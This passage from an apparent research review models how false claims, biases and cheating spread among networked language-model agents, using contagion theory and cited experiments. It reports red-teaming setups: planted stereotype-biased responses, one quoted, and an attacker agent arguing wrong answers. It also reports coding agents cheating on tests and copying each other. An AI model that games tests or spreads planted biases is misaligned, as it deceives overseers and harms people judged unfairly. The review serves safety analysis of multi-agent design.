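*R* describes how a spread begins. Percolation theory can be used to calculate how many agents have adopted once it is over.

*T* is the probability that an adopter passes the trait along a given link at any time while it is active. If each link is independently kept with probability *T* and otherwise deleted, the trait's final reach is the seed plus every agent still connected to it. Which links to delete can be decided in advance because the final reach depends only on whether each link transmits the trait, not when. Newman shows in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* that repeated exposures combine into *T* as they do on the adoption curve for simple contagion: *T* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*τ*. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), the match between spread and percolation is exact if every adopter stays active for the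 same length of time. It also requires that no agent drops the trait and later readopts it.

With *T* = 0.5, the expected number of adopters among 15 agents, seed included, is as follows.

| Architecture | Position of the seed | Expected adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One end | 2.0 |
| Chain | Middle | 3.0 |
| Hierarchy | Bottom layer | 2.6 |
| Hierarchy | Top | 4.0 |
| Star | Edge | 4.75 |
| Star | Center | 8.0 |
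| Fully connected | Anywhere | almost 15 |

In a network without loops, only one route leads from the seed to each other agent, so an agent *k* steps away adopts with probability 0.5ᵏ. A seed at the end of the chain therefore leads to an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or almost exactly 2, adopters, counting the seed itself. In the hierarchy, each layer has twice as many agents as the one above, each half as likely to adopt, so every layer adds one adopter on average. A seed at the center of the star converts an average of half of the 14 others. A seed at the edge must first convert the center, which happens half the time, and the center then converts an average of 6.5 of the remaining 13, for an average total of 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 6.5) = 4.75 adopters.

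In the fully connected team, an agent escapes only if every route to it fails. The chance that all 14 of its links fail is 0.5¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,000.

The star's *R* is 1.87 at this strength wherever the seed is, but the expected reach nearly doubles if the seed moves from the edge to the center. An architecture's *R* is therefore a poor guide to the danger from a particular agent.

Very different outcomes can also have the same average. Suppose the seed is the center of the star. Half the time someone shuts it down before it sends anything, and otherwise it stays active long enough to convert everyone. Each link still has *T* = 0.5 and the expected number of adopters is still 8, but the actual number is always 1 or 15. With independent links it would usually be between 6 and 10. Kenah and Robins show in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* that when active times vary, ordinary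 percolation still gives the right threshold and the right size for a large outbreak, but the wrong probability that one occurs. For a team whose agents run for very different lengths of time, the average reach is more trustworthy than the estimated risk of a total takeover.

### Thresholds in small teams

The percolation threshold is the value of *T* above which one seed can reach a large share of a large network. It can differ from the critical strength calculated from the eigenvalue. In a large random network where every agent has degree *d*, the percolation threshold is 1/(*d* − 1) by Newman's formula, while the eigenvalue gives 1/*d*. The eigenvalue result is lower because the calculation includes transmission from an adopter back to the agent that converted it, which matters only if agents can drop the trait and adopt it again. For degree 14, the two thresholds are close, at 0.077 and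 0.071. For degree 2, as in a long chain, they are 1 and 0.5.

Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié prove in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that if *R* is below 1, one seed reaches a share of the network that shrinks toward zero as the network grows. An *R* above 1 does not guarantee wide spread. In a chain with *T* = 0.6, *R* is about 1.2, but a seed at one end leads to at most 2.5 adopters on average, however long the chain is. A star has no sharp threshold because its final reach rises smoothly with *T*, whereas a fully connected system has one. In a fully connected team of 15 with *T* = 0.1, *R* is 1.4, and the large-network formula gives a 51% chance of a major outbreak, which would convert 51% of the agents.

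For a small team, the guarantee that applies when *R* is below 1 can be too loose to rule anything out. Draief and colleagues show that the expected number of adopters from one seed is at most √*n*/(1 − *R*) in a network of *n* agents. In a star of 15 agents with *T* = 0.2, *R* is 0.75 and the bound is 15.4, which exceeds the size of the team. The actual expected number is 3.8 when the seed is at the center.

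Chance also matters more in small teams. With *T* = 0.05 in the fully connected team, *R* is only 0.7, but the seed still has a 51% chance of converting at least one other agent, and each adopter is 7% of the team. At *T* = 0.1, which is above the threshold, the seed converts no other agent 23% of the time.

Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven adopted the behavior. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at *R* = 0.64, 19.6% at *R* = 1.20 and 58.4% at *R* = 2.40. The risk rose steadily with *R*, with no jump at 1. For teams of this size, *R* is useful for comparing designs, but keeping it just below 1 does not make a design safe.

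### What sets the strength of a link

The comparison of the four architectures assumed that every link has the same strength, whatever the architecture. Two studies give reasons to doubt this.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a contagion model to the spread of a false claim among language-model agents. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it along a link with probability *β* and drops it with probability *δ*. The number of agents holding the claim grows if *βλ* is larger than *δ*, the same condition as before with *τ* = 1/*δ* rounds of exposure.

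| Architecture | Passed on per link and round (*β*) | Dropped per round (*δ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Layered, with links within layers | 0.85 | 0.020 |
| Decentralized | 0.37 | 0.025 |

*β* was less than half as high in the decentralized system as in the layered one, which suggests that the strength of a link doesn't depend only on the agents. An agent that reads many messages may give each of them less weight, although the fit can't establish the cause. If so, the eigenvalue alone exaggerates how much worse full connection is.

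The low values of *δ* are a separate problem because they make *R* enormous or infinite. Agents in the layered system would keep the claim for 200 rounds on average, and those in the star would never drop it. Xie and colleagues therefore advise against using *R* when *δ* is close to zero. If agents hardly ever drop a claim, nearly all the agents in almost any network with two-way links end up holding it, and the architecture mainly determines how long that takes.

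Niu and colleagues consider the case where each adopter has a fixed communication budget of *b* exposures, which it divides equally among its recipients. They prove that *R* then equals *q* × *b* in every network where each agent has at least one recipient. With *b* = 2 and *q* = 0.4, an agent inside a chain delivers one exposure to each of its two neighbors, and an agent in a fully connected team of 15 delivers a seventh of an exposure to each of the others. Either agent converts 0.8 others on average while the trait is rare. Adding links no longer raises *R*, because each new link weakens the existing ones. The same result holds if each reader has a fixed amount of attention and divides it equally among its senders.

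Agents that write private messages one at a time have a nearly fixed budget. Broadcast messages and shared files don't have this limit, because the sender does no extra work to reach another reader. For these channels, a fixed strength per link is the better assumption, and adding readers raises *R*. A team can use both kinds of channel, so its communication graph alone doesn't determine *R*.

In the star of 15, the center was the more dangerous seed when each link had a fixed strength, but a fixed budget can reverse this. Suppose every adopter sends a single message to a randomly chosen contact, and any message converts its recipient. A seed at the center converts one edge agent, whose only contact is the center, so the spread ends with two adopters. A seed at the edge converts the center, which then usually converts another edge agent, for an average of 2.9 adopters.

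Even when the network does not affect *R*, it can also affect how far a behavior finally spreads. In the simulations with a fixed budget and *R* = 1.2, the share of runs with an outbreak varied from 16% to 28% across networks of different density.

### Adding links among six agents

Niu and colleagues then tested the effect of extra links with six agents, all copies of the model grok-4.3. They arranged the agents in a ring, where each had two neighbors, then added links until each had four, and finally linked every agent to all the others. Each of 36 fictional tasks had two possible answers. One agent started with the wrong answer and passed it to its neighbors. Every other agent saw the wrong answer labeled with a reliability of 0.80 and had a private source that supported the right answer, with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90.

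| Neighbors per agent | Adopters in the first generation | Adoption per exposed neighbor | Final reach among the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 33% |

The first generation grew in exact proportion to the number of neighbors, as the formula predicts when the strength per link is fixed. Niu and colleagues followed only 12 of the tasks to the end, and the figures for final reach come from those 12.

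The exactness comes from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the displayed reliabilities. It accepted the wrong answer if its own source was rated below 0.80, kept the right one if its source was rated above 0.80, and answered "UNSURE" if its source was rated exactly 0.80. Two of the six private sources were rated below 0.80, and the experimenters rotated the sources among the agents, so a third of the exposed neighbors had to adopt the wrong answer. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it can't show how often grok-4.3 would believe a false claim without reliability ratings, or whether extra neighbors would dilute each message.

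The plateau in final reach follows from the same rule. Only two of the six agents could adopt the wrong answer, and sometimes one of them was the seed, which leaves an average of 1.67 susceptible agents among the other five, or 33%. With four neighbors per agent, the wrong answer already reached all the susceptible agents. In the ring, resistant agents sometimes blocked it from reaching one.

This cap on reach would apply to real teams if some agents never adopt, whatever they see. *R* was above 1 in the two denser networks, but the wrong answer never came close to taking over the team. The formula treats each exposure as a new chance of adoption, so it can overestimate the spread when a refusal is permanent.

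### A threshold that is always exceeded

Liu (2026) reports in *Contagion Networks* that the same three agents suppress contagion when connected in a chain and amplify it when fully connected. The trait was a preference for one of five answering strategies, such as working step by step or relying on evidence. Each agent had a numerical weight for each strategy. It wrote two answers using different strategies, another agent chose the better one, and the software raised the winning strategy's weight by 8% and cut the losing strategy's by 4%. Liu's contagion coefficient measures how far the weights had moved after 20 rounds, relative to their original size. For three copies of DeepSeek-chat with different instructions for judging answers, the average coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30.

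Liu judged the two architectures by different criteria. For the chain, Liu multiplied the coefficients of three successive steps, got about 0.013, and classified this as suppression. For the fully connected architecture, Liu put the six pairwise coefficients into a matrix with ones on its diagonal and calculated the largest eigenvalue, which was 1.39. Because this is above 1, Liu classified it as a cascade.

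The 1s on the matrix's diagonal guarantee that result, because adding 1 to each diagonal entry adds 1 to every eigenvalue. If all six coefficients were 0.001, the largest eigenvalue would be 1.002, still above the threshold. Liu acknowledges that the criterion is "nearly tautological" for fully connected networks.

Without the ones, the largest eigenvalue is 0.391, or 0.296 for a mixed team of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. Both values are well below the threshold of 1, which Liu keeps, so they no longer distinguish suppression from cascade. Liu writes that the distinction still holds and recommends using these values in future.

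A 1 on the diagonal can legitimately mean that an agent keeps all of its preference from one round to the next. This corresponds to *δ* = 0 in Xie and colleagues' model, and any influence around a loop then produces growth. But that growth follows from assuming that agents never lose a preference, and the measured coefficients affect only its speed.

The coefficients are also uncertain, because they measure how far the weights moved in any direction, including away from the evaluator's preference. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the average coefficients in two comparisons were 0.13 and 0.17, compared with 0.20 and 0.15 with real evaluators. The coin flips produced an eigenvalue of about 1.19, which would also count as a cascade.

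Liu ran the fully connected team directly once, for 20 rounds. The entropy of the agents' weights, which measures how evenly they were spread over the five strategies, fell by 0.9–1.6%. The weights started perfectly even, so any change would have lowered the entropy. The run therefore provides little evidence that full connection spreads preferences further than a chain.

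## Spread when several adopters are needed

In the reproduction number, every exposure counts as a separate chance of adoption. If an agent adopts only after several of its peers have, the effect of one adopter depends on how many of the agent's other peers have adopted, so multiplying chances link by link no longer works. Sociologists model this case with thresholds, where each person adopts once a certain number or share of others have.

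### Thresholds in a crowd

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

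If *F*(*x*) is the share of the crowd with a threshold of *x* or less, and *r* is the share now rioting, then the share rioting in the next period is *F*(*r*). The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

A model's average threshold is therefore not enough to predict what a team will do. Five agents with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 all end up adopting, but if all five have a threshold of 2, the same average, none of them does. A behavior may spread more easily through a team that mixes models or tasks than through a uniform one, because the agents that adopt readily can supply the examples that the others need.

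### When extra links stop a spread

Everyone in Granovetter's crowd can see everyone else, as in a fully connected system. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) instead gives each agent its own set of neighbors. An agent adopts once at least a share *φ* of its neighbors have adopted, and it never reverts.

Watts calls an agent vulnerable if a single adopting neighbor is enough to convert it, which requires a degree of at most 1/*φ*. With *φ* = 0.18, agents with up to five neighbors are vulnerable. One seed can start a very large spread in a big random network only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that covers a sizable part of it. This happens when

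Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*p*ₖ > *z*,

where *p*ₖ is the share of agents with degree *k*, *z* is the average degree, and the sum covers only the vulnerable degrees. Dividing both sides by *z* turns this into a reproduction number that must exceed 1. Follow a random link to the agent at its end, and count that agent's onward links if it is vulnerable and zero if it is not. The average of these counts is the reproduction number.

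For *φ* = 0.18, the condition holds when agents have between about one and six neighbors on average. Watts calls this range the cascade window. Below it, the network falls into separate pieces, and above it, one adopter is too small a share of most agents' neighbors to convert them. Simple contagion with a fixed strength per link has no upper limit, because every added link helps the trait spread.

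Under this rule, an agent with many neighbors is hard to convert but can be dangerous if it is the first to adopt. Near the limits of the window, a first adopter's chance of starting a large spread is roughly proportional to its number of neighbors.

### Runs that end with almost nobody or almost everybody

Near the upper limit, large spreads are rare but nearly total. Watts ran 1,000 trials with 1,000 agents that had 6.14 neighbors on average. Only one trial produced a large spread, which reached nearly the whole network. At that rate, someone who tested such a system 500 times would have about a 60% chance of never seeing one.

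Other simulations show the same split. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) simulated the spread of a norm among agents with fixed, programmed rules. When agents interacted in pairs, seeding 5% of them spread the norm to about 91%. When they interacted in groups of three and followed the majority, seeding 5% led to only 2% adoption, but seeding 15% led to 97%. With 10% seeded, runs ended near either 1% or 96%, and none ended between 30% and 70%. Lu and colleagues changed the adoption rule along with the group size, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

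Banerjee and Moghaddas found a similar split with language models. They put 30 agents on a network in which a few had far more links than the rest, and varied how plausible the weather claim was. Plausible claims came to dominate the network, and implausible ones did not. A claim of intermediate plausibility convinced most of the agents in some runs and few in others under the same conditions, so an average reach of 50% near such a transition may not match the result of any single run.

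### Why one link is too narrow

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion complex if a person needs to hear from more than one source before adopting it. Hearing twice from the same source doesn't count. Such a contagion needs several links to cross from one neighborhood to another, and they call the number of links the width of the bridge.

They calculated the width needed on a ring in which each agent has links to its *z* nearest neighbors, half on each side. Take *z* = 6, and suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have adopted while agents 4, 5 and 6 have not. Agent 4 has links to all three adopters, agent 5 to two of them and agent 6 to one, which makes a bridge of six links. If adoption takes two adopters, agent 4 needs two of these links. Agent 5 then needs only one, because agent 4 has adopted, and agent 6 needs none, so three of the six links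 are enough.

In general, the bridge has *z*(*z* + 2)/8 links, and a contagion that needs *a* adopters uses *a*(*a* + 1)/2 of them.

| Adopters needed | Links needed | Links available | Spare links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 83% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | none |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | cannot spread |

Moving a few links to random places creates shortcuts across the ring. One shortcut is enough to carry a simple contagion to the other side. A contagion that needs two adopters requires three links between the same two neighborhoods, which is unlikely by chance, and every link moved away weakens a local bridge. Moderate rewiring can still speed up a contagion with a low threshold, because it doesn't need every link to spread, but too much rewiring stops it. On simulated grids of 40,000 agents with eight neighbors each, Centola and Macy found an abrupt change from nearly every run succeeding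 to nearly every run failing.

### Fifteen agents under two threshold rules

The 15-agent teams from the simple-contagion calculation give very different results under threshold rules. As before, links run both ways, the hierarchy has layers of one, two, four and eight agents, and no agent drops the trait.

Suppose an agent adopts after seeing two adopters. An agent at the edge of the star has only one contact, so it can never see two. The same is true of agents at the ends of the chain and in the bottom layer of the hierarchy. In any of these three architectures, two seeds can convert at most one other agent, the one between them. More generally, *s* seeds in a network without loops lead to at most 2*s* − 1 adopters, including the seeds, because each new adopter needs links to two earlier ones and a loop-free network has fewer links than agents. In the fully connected team, two seeds convert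 all 13 others in one step.

Now suppose an agent adopts when at least half of its contacts have. In the chain, no agent has more than two contacts, so one adopting neighbor is enough, and a single seed anywhere converts everyone. In the star, a seed at the center converts the 14 others at once, but six seeds at the edge convert nobody because the center needs seven. In the hierarchy, agents in the two middle layers have three contacts and need two adopters, so a single seed converts at most two others, and only if it directs two agents in the bottom layer. In the fully connected team, each agent has 14 contacts, so nobody is converted until seven agents have adopted, and then all the rest convert together.

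The table gives the smallest number of seeds that can convert the whole team when placed in the best positions. For comparison, it repeats the critical strength under simple contagion. A lower critical strength means a trait spreads more easily.

| Architecture | One exposure can be enough: critical strength | Two adopters needed: seeds | Half of contacts needed: seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.51 | 8 | 1 |
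| Hierarchy | 0.44 | 8 | 4 |
| Star | 0.27 | 14 | 1 (center) |
| Fully connected | 0.07 | 2 | 7 |

A fully connected network is the most dangerous architecture when an agent adopts a behavior after one or two of its neighbors have, and the safest when half of its neighbors must adopt first. A star network is the hardest to take over completely when each agent needs two adopting neighbors, but if the threshold is half, a single initial adopter at the hub spreads the behavior to every agent.

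Real thresholds are less sharp than this. On the S-shaped adoption curve with a threshold of three, an agent that sees one adopter has a 2% chance of adopting. If it decides independently each round, it is more likely than not to have adopted after 35 rounds. In a system that runs for a long time, the lack of a second adopter may only delay the spread.

### Between a number and a share

Language-model agents may follow neither rule exactly. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked agents running a small open model, Mistral 7B, whether they would reshare a political post. The prompt stated how many contacts the agent had and how many of them supported the post. Baumann and Starnini repeated each combination of these two numbers 200 times, with up to 155 contacts.

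Agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them (28–34%) had. With 152 contacts, the threshold was about 12 to 18 (8–12%). The number needed rose with the number of contacts, but much less than proportionally.

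Centola and Macy's account suggests that whether the share or the number of adopters matters could depend on the people who haven't adopted. The share matters when they push in the opposite direction, and the number matters when they have no influence. The opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues fit the first case because they had two opposing sides. Baumann and Starnini's prompt didn't include the remaining contacts' views.

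The content of a post also changed the kind of contagion, even with the same model and prompt. The post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" could spread largely through single exposures. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared it, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the three other posts. On a sparse network where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post jumped from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, while the others grew smoothly with the number of seeds.

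Baumann and Starnini then ran networks of 1,000 agents, calling the model for every decision, and compared the results with predictions from the single-agent measurements. The predictions were close when they accounted for how many contacts each agent had. When they averaged over the number of contacts, they showed a post taking over a network with hubs from almost no initial sharers. In the actual runs, 6–15% of agents had to share at the start, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini point out that the good predictions are partly a result of the design, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers.

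For the 15-agent teams, the half rule fits these results better than the two-adopter rule when agents have few contacts. Agents nearly always shared a post when all their contacts had. An agent at the edge of a star has the center as its only contact, so it would probably copy the center.

### Clustered and random networks of people

The theory of wide bridges predicts that a complex contagion will spread further where neighbors share neighbors. *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested this with 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each participant had a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" and received an email whenever one of them registered for a health forum. Nobody outside the study could see the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement to join.

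Centola ran six trials, each comparing a clustered network with a random network of the same size (98 to 144 people). Everyone in a trial had the same number of buddies, six or eight, and one seed sent the first invitations. After three weeks, the forum had reached 38% of people in the random networks and 54% in the clustered ones, where it also spread more than four times as fast. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register than the first alone, and a third added a smaller increase. Further invitations had no detectable effect, though few people received that many. Members with more friends in the forum were also more likely to return. HealthDay reported that 15% of those with one friend there did so, compared with more than 30% of those with two and more than 40% of those with three.

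These people did not have a strict threshold of two. Each trial started from one seed, so the first people to register had received only one invitation. Each further invitation came from a different buddy, so it is unclear whether people responded to a second source or to a second reminder.

Later work found that clustering has an advantage only under narrow conditions. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025) built a model that varied both the chance of adopting without reinforcement and the effect of reinforcement. Clustered networks did better when adoption was very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it.

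Suppose every agent has six neighbors and two linked agents have adopted a trait. Let *p*₁ be the chance that an agent adopts after seeing one adopter, and *p*₂ the chance after seeing two. In a large random network, the two adopters almost always have ten different neighbors besides each other, so they convert 10*p*₁ agents on average. If they share *c* neighbors, then *c* agents see both adopters and 10 − 2*c* see only one, for an average of (10 − 2*c*)*p*₁ + *cp*₂. Sharing neighbors therefore increases adoption only if *p*₂ is more than twice *p*₁, which means the second adopter must raise the chance of adoption by more than the first did. This never happens when each adopter has an independent chance of converting an agent, and it is impossible for any trait if *p*₁ is above 50%.

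Clustering can speed up the first step without increasing the final reach. In a large random network with six neighbors per agent, the percolation threshold is 1/5, so the trait can spread widely through single exposures alone once *p*₁ is above 20%. The clustered network has its clearest advantage when *p*₁ is below 20% and *p*₂ is several times higher.

### Clustered and random networks of language models

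Two experiments with language-model agents have compared these networks, and they point in opposite directions.

Banerjee and Moghaddas used 30 agents with six neighbors on average and made three or four of them believe that Boston would reach 36°C the next day. They ran 100 simulations on a clustered ring and 100 on a random network, each lasting 15 steps. On average, 67% of agents ended up believing the claim in the ring and 43% in the random network. If one run is drawn at random from each set, the claim spreads further in the ring about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. With Mistral-7B, the averages were 83% in the ring and 65% in the random network. With claims about commute times, they were 62% and 48%.

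The direction was the same across two models and two kinds of claim, but only for claims near the transition, where the network can make the most difference. The simulation also assumes that agents respond to shares. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that agents would respond differently to the true numbers, so the percentages themselves may not carry over. Random rewiring also gives some agents more neighbors than others, so the two networks differed in more than clustering.

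The simulation probably put the clustered ring at a disadvantage by having undecided agents decide again at every step. Even a 5% chance of adopting at each step after seeing one believer would add up to 54% over 15 steps, which makes single exposures more effective and should help the random network.

Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each of 12 networks of 256 coding agents. The clustered networks were triangular grids, in which two linked agents share two neighbors, and the random networks had their links reshuffled. On the first programming problem, cheating rose overall from 11% to 30% in three rounds, reaching 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones.

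The 30% figure covers 764 agents, the number of unplanted agents in four networks, and is the average of 34% and 26%. The comparison therefore probably involved only two networks of each kind, which would explain the low statistical power that Vaid acknowledges. Agents in the same network copy one another, so a few early cheats can change the result for the whole network. This makes the gap of 8 percentage points weaker evidence than it would be if all the agents were independent, when it would be about 2.4 standard errors.

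Cheating also started with agents other than the planted cheater. In the first round, 11% of the 191 unplanted agents cheated, or about 21 per network, but only six could see the planted cheat. Most of these first cheaters must have found the cheat themselves, perhaps after seeing honest neighbors fail the test. (The 2% rate for agents without a cheating neighbor is lower than this implies, probably because it averages over later rounds and other networks.) With so many starting points, a shortcut across the network matters less. On a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the task mattered far more than how the agents were linked.

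The two results are compatible if the traits have different adoption curves. The weather claim needed several believers to spread, which favors clustered networks. One cheater among six teammates was enough to make 76% of Vaid's agents cheat, so a second cheater can't double the effect, and single exposures are more than enough to spread the cheat through a random network. Vaid's 8-point gap is in the direction this predicts but is too uncertain to be much support. Banerjee and Moghaddas have stronger statistical evidence, but they had partly written their contagion's threshold into the prompt.

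An experiment could isolate the effect of the adoption curve by changing only the agents' instructions and keeping the model, claim and networks the same. Banerjee and Moghaddas already have suitable instructions, since their credulous agents adopted the claim after a single peer did. The claim should then reach every agent in both networks, and sooner in the random one. If agents instead need several peers to adopt first, it should spread further in the clustered network. To test cheating the same way, researchers would first have to find a model and a type of cheating for which one example rarely persuades an agent but two often do.

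Every agent in such an experiment should have six neighbors and see the true number of adopters among them. Planting two linked seeds would make reinforcement possible from the start, and runs without seeds would show how often the trait arises by itself. Many small networks would be more useful than a few large ones. If the final reach typically varies by 10 percentage points between networks of the same kind, researchers would need about 25 networks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 points.

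## The same faulty input tested in different architectures

In the calculations for 15 agents, a fully connected architecture could be the most dangerous or one of the safest, depending on how many adopters an agent needs to see before adopting the behavior itself. Four experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 compared architectures by giving several of them the same faulty input, and their rankings conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in when the agents answer, how long the faulty input lasts and what the researchers count.

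### One replaced response

Chataigner and colleagues gave teams of five identical agents three yes-or-no prediction tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether a hospital patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Each task had 1,000 profiles, split equally between men and women and between yes and no outcomes. Every agent on a team saw the same profile and answered the same question.

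The researchers replaced a chosen agent's response with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and gave a stereotype as the reason. In the income task, the reason given for women ended with "It is well known that women don't earn that much money." If the same agent answered again, it wrote its own response, but the planted one stayed in its history.

The five architectures differed in their timetables as well as their links:

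- **Chain.** The agents decide one after another, and each reads only its predecessor's decision and reason. The fifth agent's decision is final.
- **Cycle.** The fifth agent's response goes back to the first, which reconsiders its original decision and makes the final one.
- **Star.** The center decides first, the four edge agents decide after reading its response, and the center makes the final decision after reading theirs.
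- **Fully connected and mesh.** All five agents first decide independently. They then revise their decisions twice, after reading the latest responses of all four others (fully connected) or three others (mesh). A majority vote settles the result.

Decision divergence is the share of profiles on which an agent decides differently in the run with the planted response than in the matched run without it. Bias adoption, which also accounts for direction, is the share of decisions that moved toward the planted answer minus the share that moved away. If a planted response changes 250 of 1,000 decisions, 200 toward the bias and 50 away, divergence is 25% and bias adoption is 15%.

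Both measures can understate an agent's susceptibility, because a decision that already agrees with the planted answer can't move toward it. If half of an agent's decisions already agreed, a bias adoption of 30% would mean a net conversion of at least 60% of the other half.

The table gives approximate divergence for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged over the three tasks.

| Deciding agent | What it read | Had its own earlier decision | Decisions changed |
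|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, second agent | One planted response | No | 25% |
| Chain, third agent | One planted response | No | 32% |
| Star, edge agents | One planted response, from the center | No | 27% |
| Cycle, first agent | One planted response, from the fifth agent | Yes | 14% |
| Star, center | One to three planted responses out of four | Yes | Almost none |
| Star, center | Four planted responses out of four | Yes | 13.5% |

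In the fully connected and mesh networks, divergence stayed low with one to three planted responses. With four, average divergence across all agents rose to 12% in the fully connected network and slightly less in the mesh. Most of this divergence came from agents whose own responses the researchers had replaced. In the fully connected network, about 16.5% of these agents' decisions changed in the next round, and the effect then shrank as they read more responses. Decisions changed much less among agents that had only read a planted response.

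The results suggest that an independent first decision protects an agent. The last agent in the chain and the first agent in the cycle can both read one planted response just before making the final decision. The agent in the cycle, which had an earlier decision of its own to compare with the planted one, diverged much less. The center of the star also diverged less with four planted responses than an edge agent did with one.

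Agreement among the edge agents also mattered. In these teams, the center changed its decisions when all four edge agents carried the bias, but barely changed them when three did and the fourth responded normally. If the threshold had been half, the center's decisions would have changed with only two biased agents.

In the cycle, the first agent changed 28% of its final decisions when the researchers replaced the fourth agent's response, twice as many as when they replaced the fifth's, even though the bias had to pass through another agent. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent can recognize and resist a blatant stereotype, but not a version that the fifth agent has reworded. But agents in the chain often followed the blatant version, so blatancy alone can't be what protects an agent. It may help only an agent that has already made its own decision.

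These changes affected the fairness of the final decisions, measured as the gap between men and women in how often the system answered "true" when that was correct. For Qwen3-8B, the planted response widened this gap by up to 70 percentage points in the chain and 61 in the cycle. The largest increase in the fully connected network was 25 points and required four planted responses.

### Models that changed without adopting the bias

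Only Qwen3-8B clearly adopted the bias. Gemma-4-12B changed many decisions in the chain and the cycle, but about as many moved away from the bias as toward it. Replacing the fourth agent's response in the chain flipped up to 20% of Gemma's final decisions, but the gap between men and women stayed almost the same.

Gemma-4-26B-A4B's decisions tended to move away from the bias in the chain and the cycle. Its average divergence in the chain rose from 17% when the first agent carried the planted response to 30% when the fourth did. Counting every changed decision as an adoption would therefore have shown strong contagion, even though the decisions tended to move in the opposite direction. In the fully connected and mesh networks, the same model's decisions hardly changed.

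The rise from 17% to 30% is partly due to how the average is calculated. When the planted response is in the first position, the average covers four later agents, including distant ones that change less, whereas in the fourth position it covers only the next agent.

The effect of the planted response is harder to see in the three setups with substantial natural variation: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. Reasoning reduced the effect on fairness, especially in the chain and the cycle. In the reoffending task, reasoning cut divergence to at most 5%.

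The task also changed which model looked more vulnerable. In the chain, Qwen3-8B's average divergence reached 41% for reoffending and 44% for readmission, but 15% for income. Gemma-4-12B diverged more than Qwen3-8B on income and less on the other two. The ranking of architectures varied less across tasks than the ranking of models, but the evidence linking it to contagion comes mainly from one model with 8 billion parameters.

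An agent could adopt the bias without revealing it in its written reasons. Chataigner and colleagues read 50 income cases from the star and cycle architectures in which Qwen3-8B had abandoned a correct decision for the biased one. The agents dismissed evidence about women, such as education and capital gains, that they had earlier found sufficient, and accepted evidence about men that they had earlier found too weak. Some agents wrote that gender should not affect the prediction but still reversed their decision.

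### An attacker that keeps arguing

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion, that highly connected and larger systems are more vulnerable. Each team had six agents running GPT-4o-mini, including one attacker instructed to defend a wrong answer. All the agents first answered independently, then exchanged answers and reasons with their neighbors, for ten answers each. In every exchange, the attacker argued for the wrong answer and tried to explain why the others were mistaken. The normal agents were told to update their answers if they found another agent's reasoning valid.

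The best-known result is a 29.7% relative loss of accuracy in the star. On 153 statements of fact, the average accuracy of the five normal agents fell 28.2 percentage points, from 95.0% before they heard from the attacker to 66.8% at the end.

Yu and colleagues also ran teams without attackers. The losses below are each architecture's final accuracy without attackers minus its final accuracy with them, in percentage points. The figure before each slash is for one attacker, and the figure after it is for two.

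| Architecture | Facts | Commonsense questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9.5 / 12.3 | 0.4 / 2.2 | 3.9 / 4.9 |
| Cycle | 13.7 / 20.1 | 2.9 / 9.0 | 4.9 / 9.1 |
| Binary tree | 17.6 / 29.2 | 5.4 / 20.7 | 4.6 / 19.5 |
| Star | 26.1 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.7 | 4.6 / 16.2 |
| Fully connected | 13.1 / 35.0 | 5.5 / 22.9 | 3.5 / 15.9 |

With one attacker, the number of links does not explain which teams lost the most accuracy. The fully connected team lost less than the star and the tree on facts, and the least of all on math. Yu and colleagues compared final accuracy with a standard measure of how closely a network connects its members and found an average rank correlation of 0.07 over the three tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1.

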